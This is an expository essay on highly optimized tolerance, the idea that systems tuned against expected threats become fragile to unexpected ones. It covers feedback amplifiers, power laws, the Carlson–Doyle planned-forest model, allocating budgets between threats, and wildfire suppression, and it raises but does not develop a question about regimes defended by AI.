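# Robustness and fragility in highly optimized systems, from aircraft and cells to regimes defended by AI

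## The claim that robustness against one threat is paid for elsewhere

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when something disturbs it. Engineers and biologists have repeatedly found that aircraft, power grids and living cells that easily withstand expected disturbances can fail badly under small, unexpected ones. In the late 1990s the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed an explanation, which they named highly optimized tolerance, or HOT. Control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct their own errors, has a related theorem.

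A regime can fall to a revolt by its population, a coup by its own officers or an invasion. If its rulers used artificial intelligence to prevent all three, with surveillance that catches every conspiracy and machines in place of soldiers who might refuse an order, would the pattern hold and other dangers grow as a result, or would the regime simply be safer? No regime has done this yet, so the evidence has to come from better-understood systems and from governments that have tried parts of it. Comparing an aircraft with a government requires definitions that fit both.

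### Robust in what respect, and against what

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call a property of a system robust if it holds up under a set of disturbances. Anyone who uses the word must therefore specify the system, the property, the disturbances, and how much change counts as a loss. Fragility is the opposite and requires the same details. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, reserve "fragility" for large, harmful changes that small but specific variations can set off. A system is fragile, then, where a small disturbance, or one the designer left out of the set, causes a large loss of the property in question.

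Alderson and Doyle remark that a roof can be waterproof and still bear loads poorly. It might keep the rooms dry through forty years of rain and cave in under a single heavy snowfall. We therefore can't say whether a roof is "robust" without naming the threat, but a builder can determine whether it keeps out rain or would stand under a metre of snow.

No system withstands everything, so naming a disturbance that would wreck a robust system proves little. The claim worth testing is that the system's robustness and fragility are connected. People who make this claim may mean that a defence leaves another threat unchanged, makes it worse, or creates a new one.

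### Neglected, exchanged and created threats

A neglected threat is one that a design leaves unaddressed because the resources went to likelier threats. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup flight computer in case the main one failed. On the first flight, Alderson and Doyle recount, a software fault crashed the backup and, moments later, the main computer. This was a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a flaw or dependency. The backup protected the rocket against a fault in one computer but not against a fault in the software that both ran. It did not make the software fault any worse, though, since a rocket with a single computer would also have failed.

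To show that a threat was neglected, one must therefore show that the design devoted few resources to it and that the defence against another threat did not make it more likely or more damaging. A threat's share of failures is a poor guide to the second point. If coups and revolts had caused six in ten regime falls and then stopped, other causes would account for every later fall, even if none of them had become more common.

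In an exchange, one threat grows because another shrank. A fixed budget or a mathematical law can force this. If a ruler splits an army into rival units so that none can take the capital alone, the army might fight worse against an invader. If it does, the ruler has reduced the risk of a coup but increased the risk of defeat in war. Showing an exchange requires strengthening and weakening the defence while holding the rest of the system fixed, and finding that one threat rises as the other falls. Showing that the exchange is unavoidable also requires a proof, or a thorough search, to establish that no available design lowers both threats.

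Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation*, searched mathematical models of five gene circuits for parameter values that make two sensitivities small at once. Each sensitivity measures how far the steady level of a protein moves when one parameter shifts by 1 percent. They found no conflict between the two goals in three circuits. In the other two, some pairs of sensitivities had a trade-off, so that at the best settings one could be lowered only by raising the other. For instance, a gene whose protein represses its own production cannot be insensitive both to the strength of that repression and to its cooperativity, the degree to which one bound molecule helps the next to bind. A trade-off therefore has to be demonstrated case by case, even among simple circuits of the same family. Avoiding the trade-off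 does not make a circuit robust either, since a gene that stimulates its own production avoids it but still amplifies every change in feedback strength.

Some trade-offs take time to appear. Frank (2023) argues in *Robustness and complexity* that once a living system corrects the errors of its parts well, natural selection on the parts themselves weakens, and they may become less reliable over generations. Anyone who measured the parts soon after the correction evolved would miss this decay. No law requires it, so it is harder to predict than a trade-off that follows from an equation.

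A created threat is a failure that exists only because the defence exists. *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson's summary of a project funded by the James S. McDonnell Foundation (JSMF), gives the car airbag as an example. An airbag protects passengers in fast head-on collisions but endangers small children in the front seat, even if it goes off while the car is stationary. Csete and Doyle imagine a Lego robot with sensors and software for avoiding obstacles. A small software bug could make the robot steer into obstacles, a failure that simpler toys do not have. For a ruler, the plainest example is an armed bodyguard, who could shoot the ruler.

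We can test whether a defence created a threat by removing the defence, or imagining it removed, and checking whether the failure is still possible. If it isn't, the defence created the threat, but it may still be worth having. *Degeneracy*, a 2010 paper on biological robustness, argues that new protective parts can be a net benefit as long as the conditions they protect against outweigh, in frequency and impact, the conditions they make dangerous. Designers can also repair the fault, as they did by adding sensors that estimate a passenger's size before the airbag fires. Each repair adds a layer with its own weaknesses, and Carlson calls the result a complexity spiral.

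### What to compare a tuned system with

The fair comparison for a real defence is an untuned system that has the same resources and does the same amount of work, rather than an imaginary defence that never fails. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle describe an untuned highway as a road network with no lanes, dividers, traffic laws or collision avoidance. It would jam at traffic levels far below those that ordinary highways carry every day. On a real highway, one accident that blocks a lane can hold up a very long line of cars, but the untuned road would already have jammed at the same volume of traffic. Someone who compared the busy highway with a quiet country lane would be blaming the design for delays caused by heavier traffic.

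According to JSMF's summary, a system performs better overall with its defence, but in rare circumstances it does worse than it would have without it. An average could hide this, so a comparison needs at least two figures, the loss under disturbances the designer expected and the loss under others. A regime would have to be compared with one that has similar revenue, soldiers and population but lacks the specialized defence. Such pairs are hard to find, because rulers who fear coups differ from other rulers in many ways besides how they organize their armies.

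### Feedback and power laws

Feedback means measuring a system's output and using the error to correct its input, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Its modern engineering history began with the telephone. In the 1920s long-distance lines needed powerful amplifiers, but the vacuum tubes in them drifted so much that somebody had to adjust the current every hour. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, explains the remedy that Harold Black of Bell Labs found in 1927. Black subtracted a fraction β of the output from the input. If the bare amplifier multiplies a signal by A, the amplifier with feedback multiplies it by

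A / (1 + Aβ),

which is very close to 1/β when A is large. Take β = 0.1. If A falls by half, from 100,000 to 50,000, the overall gain moves only from 9.999 to 9.998. Black gave up most of the amplification and got steadiness for it. The gain now depends on β, which two resistors set, and in Khammash's worked example a 1 percent change in either resistor shifts the output by about 0.91 percent. This was a good bargain, because precise resistors are much easier to make than precise amplifiers. Khammash also makes the comparison fairly, choosing the input of the bare amplifier so that both versions produce the same output before anything varies.

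Correction takes time, and late correction can do harm. A person in a shower with slow pipes turns the tap towards hot, feels nothing, turns it further, and is scalded a few seconds later. Similarly, when a disturbance to a feedback loop changes at certain speeds, the correction arrives out of step and adds to the error. Engineers describe this with the sensitivity function, written S, whose size is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. Feedback helps at frequencies where this factor is below 1 and makes things worse where it is above 1. Csete and Doyle call feedback both powerful and dangerous for this reason.

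A power law is a distribution in which the frequency of events falls as a fixed power of their size. Human heights do not follow a power law. According to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. The probability density of size x is proportional to x^−α, and the chance of an event of size x or larger falls as x^−(α−1). With α = 2.5, events at least ten times as large are about 32 times rarer, so large events are rare but not negligible. The mean describes such quantities poorly. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the mean population of American towns in 2000 as 8,226, but a large part of the population lived in cities many times that size.

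Power laws come up in the study of robustness because the HOT model produces them, with many small losses and a few enormous ones. But Newman lists several other mechanisms that produce power laws without a designer, so a power law in the sizes of blackouts or wars would not show that anyone had tuned the system. Power laws are also easy to misidentify. They make a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but other distributions also look roughly straight over a limited range. Clauset and colleagues tested twenty-four data sets that earlier researchers had thought followed power laws, and could rule out a power law for some of them. In practice, the law often holds only above some minimum size. The review *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes continuing doubts about how common power laws are.

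### From telephone amplifiers to cells and networks

Black published the theory of the new amplifier in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (1934), including a way to stop it from "singing", the howl a circuit makes when it keeps amplifying its own output. The mathematician Hendrik Bode joined Bell Labs in 1926 and its mathematical research group in 1929, according to the National Academies Press' *Memorial Tributes*. His paper *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design* (1940) opens with the designer's mixed emotions, since feedback can greatly improve an amplifier, but only if the designer can keep it from singing. Bode compares the engineer to a young man who has invited a lady to the theatre with $2.65 in his pockets. He gave the full treatment in *Network Analysis and Feedback Amplifier Design* (1945), and the law that limits what feedback can do across all frequencies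 combined is now named after him.

Carlson and Doyle came to the subject through a dispute in physics over what causes power laws. Many physicists then explained them by self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems drift to a tipping point without design. In *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999), Carlson and Doyle proposed instead that engineering or natural selection produces power laws through tradeoffs between yield, the cost of resources and tolerance to risk. They listed four marks of such systems: high performance under the uncertainties the design allows for, extreme sensitivity to design flaws and unforeseen disturbances, specialized structure, and power laws. In a shorter companion paper, they ranked power laws as the least important of the four. They went further in *Complexity and robustness* (2002), arguing that specialized structure and "robust yet fragile" behaviour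 are inevitably intertwined and are not accidents of evolution or design.

Biologists quickly took up the phrase. Csete and Doyle argued in the same year that cells and airliners have converged on similar layers of control, and they presented Bode's limit to biologists as a "conservation of fragility". Others used the idea more modestly. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control*, a study of how tissues regulate their growth, treats control as a way of moving fragility to where parts are more reliable or errors matter less. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, tested the hypothesis on three models of cell division. Outside tests like this one matter a good deal because Doyle co-wrote so many of the founding papers.

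By 2010 Alderson and Doyle were applying the idea to the Internet and other networks, and warning that automated controls can cause extreme failures if they break down or an attacker hijacks them. They wrote that the most serious limitation of their approach was that it left out the human and policy issues, which can matter more than the technology.

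## A model forest planted for the highest yield

Carlson and Doyle introduced highly optimized tolerance with a model forest on a square grid. They kept the grid small, 32 cells by 32, so that a picture could show every tree, and they stressed that the model was not a realistic representation of any forest. It is useful because a reader can follow exactly what the forester gains by planning and what could then go wrong.

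Each of the 1,024 cells either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If the cell is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads to any tree directly above, below, left or right of a burning one, until it has burned the whole connected cluster. The yield Y is the share of cells that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might have landed:

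Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩,

where ρ is the density, the share of cells planted, and ⟨f⟩ is the average share of cells that burn. Every empty cell costs the forester a tree but may stop a fire.

The forester knows exactly how likely a spark is to land at each spot. Carlson and Doyle used the tail of a bell curve in each direction, so sparks are most common in the upper left corner. They are roughly two hundred times rarer halfway along one edge from that corner, and hundreds of thousands of times rarer halfway along the other.

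### Random and planned planting

Suppose first that the forester ignores the sparks and plants each cell with the same probability. At low densities the trees stand in small, separate clumps, so fires burn little and the yield nearly equals the density. At a critical density, about 0.59 on a large grid, the clumps join into a single cluster that spans the forest. Beyond that point extra trees mostly add fuel. On a very large grid the yield is

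Y = ρ − P²,

where P is the share of all cells that belong to the spanning cluster. P is squared because it is both the chance that the spark hits the cluster and the share of the grid that then burns. At a density of 0.8 nearly every tree belongs to the cluster, so the yield is only about 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. On the small grid, random planting did best near the critical density, with 55 percent of the cells planted and 49 percent still holding trees after the fire.

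Deliberate layouts yield much more. Carlson and Doyle first restricted the forester to clearing whole rows and columns, which divides the forest into rectangles. The best set of cuts gave a density of 0.85 and a yield of 0.75. They then tried a procedure closer to natural selection, in which the forester starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that leaves the expected yield highest. This forester never plans ahead and examines only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, yet the density and the yield both reached 0.93. About 72 cells were empty, and the average fire was too small to make the density and yield differ at two decimal places.

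The search can be much less thorough than this. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) describes a version in which the forester compares a limited number of cells before planting each tree. With no comparisons the planting is random, and more comparisons generally raise the yield. Carlson and Doyle found that even a little design produces HOT forests.

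In the planned forest, the empty cells form walls around compact blocks of trees. The blocks are small near the corner where sparks are most likely and large far away from it, where a wall would seldom stop a fire. The forester accepts the risk of a very large fire where sparks are least likely. Most fires are therefore small and a few are enormous, and for many spark distributions, including bell curves, the sizes follow a power law.

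The best spacing between walls is easiest to work out on a line of cells with evenly spread sparks. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) derive it in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*. If trees cost nothing to plant and the line has N cells, the forester should leave one cell empty after every √(N + 1) − 1 trees. For 10,000 cells, that means a gap after every 99 trees. The gaps take up 1 percent of the line, and the average fire burns about another 1 percent. Closer gaps would take up more extra land than they saved from fire, and wider gaps would let fires burn more extra trees than the forester gained by planting.

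### A gap in a wall and sparks in the wrong place

One tree planted in a wall is enough to let a fire through. Suppose that a block of 10 trees near the corner receives half of all sparks, and that a wall separates it from a block of 200 trees that receives 1 percent of them. Fires in the two blocks burn

0.5 × 10 + 0.01 × 200 = 7 trees

on average. If someone now plants a tree in the wall and joins the blocks, about 51 percent of sparks burn all 211 trees, and the average loss rises to about 108. The forester has gained one tree and lost a hundred. Carlson and Doyle contrast this with a random forest, where small changes of this kind do not alter the distribution of fires.

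Sparks in unexpected places do damage even if every wall is intact. Carlson and Doyle took a forest planned for sparks that follow a bell curve and let the sparks fall evenly across it instead. Larger fires then became more common than small ones, in proportion to their size, because the chance that a spark hits a block was now proportional to the block's area. In the example above, the block of 200 trees used to burn fifty times less often than the block of 10, but would now burn twenty times more often.

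Neither failure makes the planned forest worse than a random forest with as many trees. At a density of 0.93, almost all the trees in a random forest are in one cluster, so nine sparks in ten burn nearly everything, and the yield is below 0.1 wherever the sparks are concentrated. The planned forest still loses only the block that the spark hits, or two blocks if there is a gap between them. Showing that tuning did harm would require comparing the planned forest with one that has the same number of empty cells but blocks of equal size. Equal blocks are the best plan when sparks fall evenly, but they give up some yield when sparks don't.

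### Dividing a fixed budget between threats

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, took the map out of the problem and kept only probabilities, losses and resources. Threat i occurs with probability pᵢ, and the designer spends rᵢ on defence against it. In the simplest case the loss from the threat is 1/rᵢ, so doubling the spending halves the loss. (Doyle and Carlson use 1/rᵢ − 1, so that complete protection means no loss at all, but subtracting a constant does not change the best allocation.) The designer has a total budget R and wants to minimize the expected loss,

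p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + … + pₙ/rₙ, with r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = R.

At the best allocation the designer cannot gain by moving a little money from one threat to another, so the last unit of money must save the same amount everywhere. A small increase in rᵢ saves pᵢ/rᵢ² per unit spent. Setting this equal to a single number λ for every threat gives rᵢ = √(pᵢ/λ), and choosing λ so that the spending adds up to R gives

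rᵢ = R √pᵢ / (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √pₙ).

Spending is proportional to the square root of the probability. A threat nine times as likely as another gets three times the money.

Take a town with a budget of 1 that expects one disaster, a flood with probability 0.9 or an earthquake with probability 0.1. The formula assigns 0.75 to floods and 0.25 to earthquakes. The expected loss is

0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6.

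An equal split would lose 0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.5 = 2, so tuning saves the town a fifth of its expected loss. But suppose the forecast has the probabilities the wrong way round. The tuned town then loses

0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.73,

while the equal split still loses 2, because it treats both disasters alike.

If the true probability of a flood is q, the tuned town's expected loss is q/0.75 + (1 − q)/0.25, which simplifies to 4 − 8q/3. An equal split has an expected loss of 2. The town's 90 percent forecast can therefore be quite wrong, and tuning will still do better than an equal split as long as q is above 0.75.

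Doubt about the forecast also changes the best plan. If the planners think there is a one-in-five chance that the two probabilities are swapped, the overall chance of a flood is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This is just below the break-even point, so the original plan is slightly worse than an equal split. Applying the formula to 0.74 and 0.26 gives a better plan than either, with shares of about 0.63 and 0.37.

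| Plan | Flood share | Earthquake share | Expected loss, forecast right | Expected loss, forecast swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the forecast | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 3.73 |
| Tuned with one chance in five of a swap | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.70 | 2.58 |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The planners who allowed for error lose 0.10 when the forecast is right but save 1.15 when it is wrong. Much of the fragility in the example comes from overconfidence, and a designer who optimizes with a realistic estimate of uncertainty produces a less fragile system.

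With more extreme probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the tuned town's expected loss is only 1.20, but it rises to 10.85 if the two are swapped. Doyle and Carlson argue more generally that errors are most dangerous for threats the designer thought improbable, since those received the least protection. They add that a design that follows the assumed probabilities more closely performs better but is potentially riskier.

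With the budget fixed at 1, the earthquake is an exchanged threat. Moving from an equal split to the tuned plan cuts the damage of a flood from 2 to 1.33 but doubles the damage of an earthquake from 2 to 4. A larger budget could lower both. Compared with a town that spent nothing on either disaster, however, the tuned town has only neglected earthquakes, because it spends less on them than on floods but doesn't increase the damage they do.

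The square root applies to the simplest case. In a two-dimensional forest, a forester who halves the width of the blocks needs twice as much wall per hectare but cuts the area of each block to a quarter. The loss is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the spending on walls. The same derivation then yields a cube root, so a threat nine times as likely gets only about twice the money. Spending varies less with the likelihood of the threat because each extra length of wall saves so much where walls are scarce.

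### Power laws without a designer

Self-organized criticality is the rival explanation of power laws, and its standard example is the sandpile model that Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published in 1987. As Marković and Gros explain, grains drop one at a time on random cells of a grid. A cell that collects four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may topple in turn. Grains leave only at the edge of the grid. Eventually the pile settles into a state where one more grain may do nothing or set off an avalanche across the whole grid.

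A forest can organize itself in a similar way. Trees sprout at random in empty cells, and sparks land evenly. Fires stay small while the forest is thin, so its density rises until a large fire thins it out again. This cycle keeps the density near the critical value, and the fire sizes follow a power law even though nobody chose where the trees grow.

The self-organized forest is sparse and has a low yield, and its ragged clusters look alike at every scale. The planned one is dense and productive, with regular blocks whose sizes reflect where sparks usually land. The planned forest produces power laws over a range of densities, whereas a random forest produces them only at the critical point. Most importantly, moving the sparks hardly affects the self-organized forest, because its layout never depended on them. Large fires there come from small events that happened to spread, while those in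 the planned forest come from the forester's decision to accept rare large losses in return for fewer common ones.

The theories also imply different exponents, the numbers that determine how quickly large events become rare. In the self-organized forest, according to Doyle and Carlson, fires at least ten times as large are only about 1.4 times rarer. In their allocation model for two dimensions, they are about 3.2 times rarer, which is much closer to records of real wildfires. For web pages, which an author divides into linked files along one dimension, the model predicts that transfers at least ten times as large are ten times rarer, which agreed well with data from 130,000 file transfers at Boston University in the mid-1990s. The effect of dimension also distinguishes the theories, since going from two dimensions to one makes large events rarer in the HOT model but more common in the standard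 models of self-organized criticality.

HOT does not give a single exponent, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the forest and found that fires ten times as large should be about 32 times rarer, which does not match real fires. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, traced the difference to the spacing of the firebreaks. In a one-dimensional model that covers both cases, small fires behind closely spaced breaks follow one exponent and large fires between distant breaks follow the other. They also note that the allocation model gives a smooth power law only if the data are dense, for instance because the data combine many separate systems. A researcher could therefore match several slopes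 after the fact by choosing among versions of HOT.

Carlson and Doyle suggest a more direct test, which is to rearrange a system slightly or replace its special parts with more random ones. If its behaviour changes radically, design probably explains the original behaviour.

Later work in economics has made the theories harder to tell apart. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) argues that optimization often drives a system to a fragile critical point, and gives low inventories and tight timetables as examples. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes the tipping point by the average number of further failures that one failure sets off. A disruption dies out if this number is below one and can spread through the whole system if it is above one. Firms that cut spare stock to save money may unintentionally push the number towards one. But the fragile state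 disappears if firms have enough alternative suppliers, so the paper treats fragility as a design choice. On this account, too, people can make a system fragile by optimizing it, but they do so through many separate decisions to cut costs, without any map of expected threats.

### Giving up a little yield

The planned forest has an occasional enormous fire even if every wall is sound and the sparks land as predicted. Newman and colleagues objected that few real owners would accept this. Maximizing the average yield treats a fire that destroys 90 percent of the forest as only 1.8 times as bad as one that destroys half. An owner who lives off the forest would consider it far worse than that.

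They therefore had the forester maximize the average of a utility function,

u(s) = (1 − s)ᵃ / a,

where s is the share of the forest that burns. With a = 1 this is the original problem. Lower values of a make the forester more averse to risk. At a = −3, a fire that burns 90 percent of the forest costs about 143 times as much utility as one that burns half, and for any negative a the loss of the entire forest is infinitely bad. Newman and colleagues called the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

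The forester now builds more walls where sparks are rare and fewer near the dangerous corner. Small fires still follow the power law, but the probability of the largest ones drops sharply, and for negative a it approaches zero as the fire approaches the size of the forest. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with sparks distributed along a bell curve, the average yield was 0.904 for the original design, 0.900 at a = −3 and 0.888 at a = −5. Removing the catastrophic fires therefore reduced the yield by less than two percentage points. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss could be larger in other models, including the allocation model with its separate threats.

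Newman and colleagues also conjectured that such a forest would better withstand gaps in the walls and sparks in unexpected places. Its largest blocks are smaller, so a fire that spreads from one block to another, or starts where nobody expected, has less to burn. The argument is plausible, and Carlson and Doyle similarly suggested backing off slightly from the peak, to a forest with a yield of 0.91 instead of 0.93. But Newman and colleagues did not test their conjecture by opening gaps or moving the sparks.

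It does hold in the example of the town. If the planners minimize the average of the squared loss, which penalizes large losses more, they assign about 0.68 to floods and 0.32 to earthquakes. Their expected loss rises from 1.60 to 1.64 if the forecast is right and falls from 3.73 to 2.92 if the probabilities are swapped. Guarding against large losses thus also protects the town against an error in the forecast, which the planners never considered. However, an example with two threats is a very small test, and the protection is only partial, since an equal split would give a lower expected loss after the swap.

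Vorobeychik and colleagues did move the sparks, in a study of forests divided among several owners. They split a 128-by-128 grid into equal square plots, each with its own owner, who planted to maximize that plot's yield alone, less any cost of planting. With one owner, this is the HOT forest. The owners adjusted their planting to one another over repeated rounds until the arrangement roughly settled. The researchers then moved the centre of the spark distribution from the upper left corner to random places on the grid and averaged the results of 30 to 80 moves.

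Forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners were clearly less fragile than the forest with one. In most settings, forests with up to somewhat fewer than 256 owners also stayed close to the best possible result under the original lightning. The divided forests were less fragile because separate owners also protect their plots against fires from careless neighbours, while a single owner puts nearly all the firebreaks near the dangerous corner. With just 16 owners, the firebreaks were already spread almost evenly across the grid. The owners' precautions against one another therefore also protected the forest from misplaced lightning, although nobody had tried to prepare for it.

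Dividing the forest among more owners also made large fires larger, even under the expected lightning. With 4,096 owners, each plot had only four cells, too few for a firebreak to be worthwhile except near the corner. If trees were also free to plant, almost all owners filled their plots with trees, and the yield fell nearly to zero. Still, moderately divided forests kept most of the tuned forest's yield without its extreme sensitivity to where the sparks land.

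### What the forester takes for granted

Everything above depends on protection being scarce. The designer has either a fixed amount of protection or a penalty for each unit used, and Manning and colleagues note that this choice makes little difference to the pattern of losses. If protection used no resources, the forester would wall off every part of the forest and would not have to neglect rare threats. Even in the model, scarcity eases as the grid grows, because the walls are one cell wide and take up a smaller share of the land, so the best possible yield approaches 1.

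The designer also trusts the spark distribution completely, whereas real designers learn from events and can revise their plans. Marković and Gros point out that a system that keeps adapting can stay close to the best design in a changing environment, as long as the changes are slow compared with the adaptation. A forester who can move the walls faster than the spark distribution changes is therefore at little risk from a bad forecast. Sudden changes remain dangerous, as do threats so rare that the forester can't learn from them before they do serious damage.

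Doyle and Carlson's basic model also assumes that the probability of each event stays the same however the designer spends the money, although they worked on versions in which it can change. A human opponent, unlike lightning, might look for the largest block of trees. An enemy who could see the tuned town's budget and choose the disaster would choose an earthquake every time and inflict a loss of 4. Against an equal split, either disaster would inflict a loss of 2. If the opponent chooses after seeing the plan, the equal split is the best the town can do with a budget of 1, even though it is the worst of the three plans in the table when disasters occur by chance and the forecast is right.

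Finally, an empty cell never starts a fire, so the forest can contain neglected and exchanged threats but no created ones, such as the airbag that injures a child in a stationary car. A forester in the model might build too few walls or put them in the wrong places, but building no walls at all would never be safer.

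## Wildfires in California and the effects of putting fires out

As in the model forest, most real wildfires are small, and a few account for nearly all the area burned. In Los Padres National Forest, on the central coast of California, about 800 fires burned 9,900 square kilometres between 1911 and 1995, and the 15 largest accounted for half of that area. Highly optimized tolerance is one possible explanation for this pattern. Government agencies in the American West have also tried for over a century to defend against fires by putting them out.

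### Fitting the allocation model to fire records

Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, compared fire records with the allocation model, in which a designer divides a fixed budget between threats. Carlson and Doyle were among the co-authors. In the version for fires, the resource is the length of the barrier that stops a fire and the loss is the area burned. The model then predicts that the number of fires of size l or larger is

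P(l) = A × [1/√(C + l) − 1/√(C + L)].

A scales the curve to the number of fires in the record, while C and L mark the small and large ends of the range. Between C and L, the curve is close to a power law with a slope of −1/2 on logarithmic axes, so the number of fires above a given size falls tenfold when that size increases 100-fold. The researchers chose C and L to suit each record, but the slope came from the theory.

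They first reanalysed four published catalogues: 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land, 298 in the Australian Capital Territory, 164 in Alaska, and 120 large fires in the western United States between 1150 and 1960, recorded in tree rings. They then added Los Padres. The curve fitted all five data sets closely, but the self-organized forest model's slope of about −0.15 is much too shallow.

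They then simulated fires in the Santa Monica Mountains in southern California with HFire, which calculates how fast flames spread based on the slope, weather and vegetation, and lets burned ground grow back. The simulation had eight ignitions a year and four spells of Santa Ana winds, which are unusually hot, dry and fast. The results from 500 simulated years matched the Los Padres curve almost perfectly. Only the two largest fires differed, which was expected because the simulated area was about a tenth the size of Los Padres.

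HFire does not optimize anything, and no forester plans its landscape. Moritz and colleagues suggest that plants and fire have shaped each other for millennia, so a simulator that uses real vegetation maps may start with a well-organized landscape. But they also spread the ignitions evenly, so the match did not depend on barriers clustering where sparks are common, as they do in the planned forest. Ordinary fire physics on real hills may be enough to produce the match. Moritz and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove the theory, and that nobody knows of a selection process that acts on whole ecosystems.

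One of their simulations does seem to show fragility. When they let a flammable non-native grass grow in the first years after each fire, the grass spread until most fires burned nearly the whole landscape. They did not test whether a less organized landscape would have been less vulnerable to the grass.

### Why two versions of the theory predict different slopes

The steeper power law that Newman and colleagues derived for the planned forest has a slope of −3/2. Yet both versions of the theory contain the same relation between the size l of a fire and a probability p:

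p ∝ l^(−3/2).

They differ in what p stands for. In the planned forest, p is the density of sparks at one spot. If the sparks follow a bell curve in each direction, the chance that a spark lands where the density is lower is also proportional to p. Sparks in those places start larger fires, so the chance of a fire of size l or larger also falls as l^(−3/2).

In the allocation model, p is the probability of a whole category of fires. The chance of a fire of size l or larger is the sum of p over every category with fires at least that large, so it depends on how the categories are spaced. The sum falls roughly as l^(−1/2) if the categories contain fires of 1, 2, 3, 4 hectares and so on, but as l^(−3/2) again if each category's fires are four times as large as the last. The successful slope of −1/2 therefore depends both on optimization and on the dense, evenly spaced data that Manning and colleagues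 assume. The steeper slope they expect for small fires is hard to check because agencies rarely record such fires.

The slope of real fire records also varies. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) cites an analysis of 18 regions of the United States whose exponents correspond to slopes between −0.3 and −0.75. The allocation model predicts −0.5 for every region. For fires in Angola, the same paper selects a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of fire size follows a bell curve. The log-normal fitted fires from about 10 hectares upwards, while the power law fitted only those above 60 hectares, which left out more than three-quarters of the fires that the log-normal covered.

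### Weather, terrain and fuel

Terrain may explain part of the pattern. In *Evidence for scale-dependent topographic controls on wildfire spread*, Povak, Hessburg and Salter (2018) compared about 11,000 Californian fires with the terrain they burned. They divided the land into patches, such as slopes that face north or south, and found that the sizes of patches and fires followed similar power laws in most regions. Fires also tended to stop at valley bottoms, at roads and where a slope changed direction. The terrain was not designed to contain fires, so if fire sizes follow it, a power law can arise without optimization.

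Terrain had the most influence on fires below about 10,000 hectares. In the earlier *Empirical evidence for multi-scaled controls on wildfire size distributions in California* (2014), Povak, Hessburg and Salter found that a simple power law fitted only fires between about 100 and 10,000 hectares.

The largest fires depend more on the weather. Those in Los Padres and the Santa Monica Mountains mostly coincided with Santa Ana winds, which can reach 80 kilometres an hour while humidity falls below 5 percent. *Climate change has increased the odds of extreme regional forest fire years globally* (2025) also finds that, across most of the world's forests, extreme fire years typically coincide with fire weather so severe that it occurs about once in 15 years.

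Past fires limit later ones by using up fuel. *In Alaska, Wildfires Help Prevent Future Burns. Will That Feedback Loop Hold?* (Scharping, 2026) reports that Alaska would have five times as much fire activity without the young vegetation that earlier fires left behind. Alaska resembles the self-organized forest more than the planned one, because its barriers to fire are wherever the last fires happened to burn.

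The sizes of fires are therefore weak evidence of whether a defence makes other threats worse. Firefighting is a better test because people chose it and can vary how much of it they do.

### The fires that crews can put out

The US Forest Service stops about 99 percent of fires before they reach 300 acres (121 hectares), according to the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026). Crews succeed mostly against low-intensity fires in moderate weather. For example, if ten fires a year would each burn 100 hectares, nine mildly and one severely, putting out the nine mild ones would raise the severe share of the burned area from 10 percent to 100 percent, even though the severe fire would be no larger.

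Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression bias. They measured it by simulation because firefighting affects nearly every landscape, which would have left a field study with nothing to compare against. They started each simulated fire on a random day of a 150-day season, with randomly generated wind and moisture, and let it burn under five policies. In one, nobody fought the fire. In three, crews arrived after four hours, two hours or one hour, and fought mild fire more effectively than intense fire. In the fifth, called progressive suppression, crews let mild fire spread and concentrated on more intense fire. The simulation also covered 25 levels of dryness and 25 levels of fuel. Each range was equivalent to 240 years of change and included about five million fires.

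Under the most aggressive policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was, on average, more than double what it was without firefighting. Average severity rose by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3. At the modelled rate, climate change would have taken 102 years to make unsuppressed fires that much more severe.

As the simulated climate dried, burned area also grew faster with aggressive firefighting, doubling every 14 years under the most aggressive policy and every 39 years without firefighting. Aggressive firefighting still reduced the total area burned. Growth was faster because crews stopped nearly all fires in mild conditions, so burned area started very low, but they could do little in extreme conditions.

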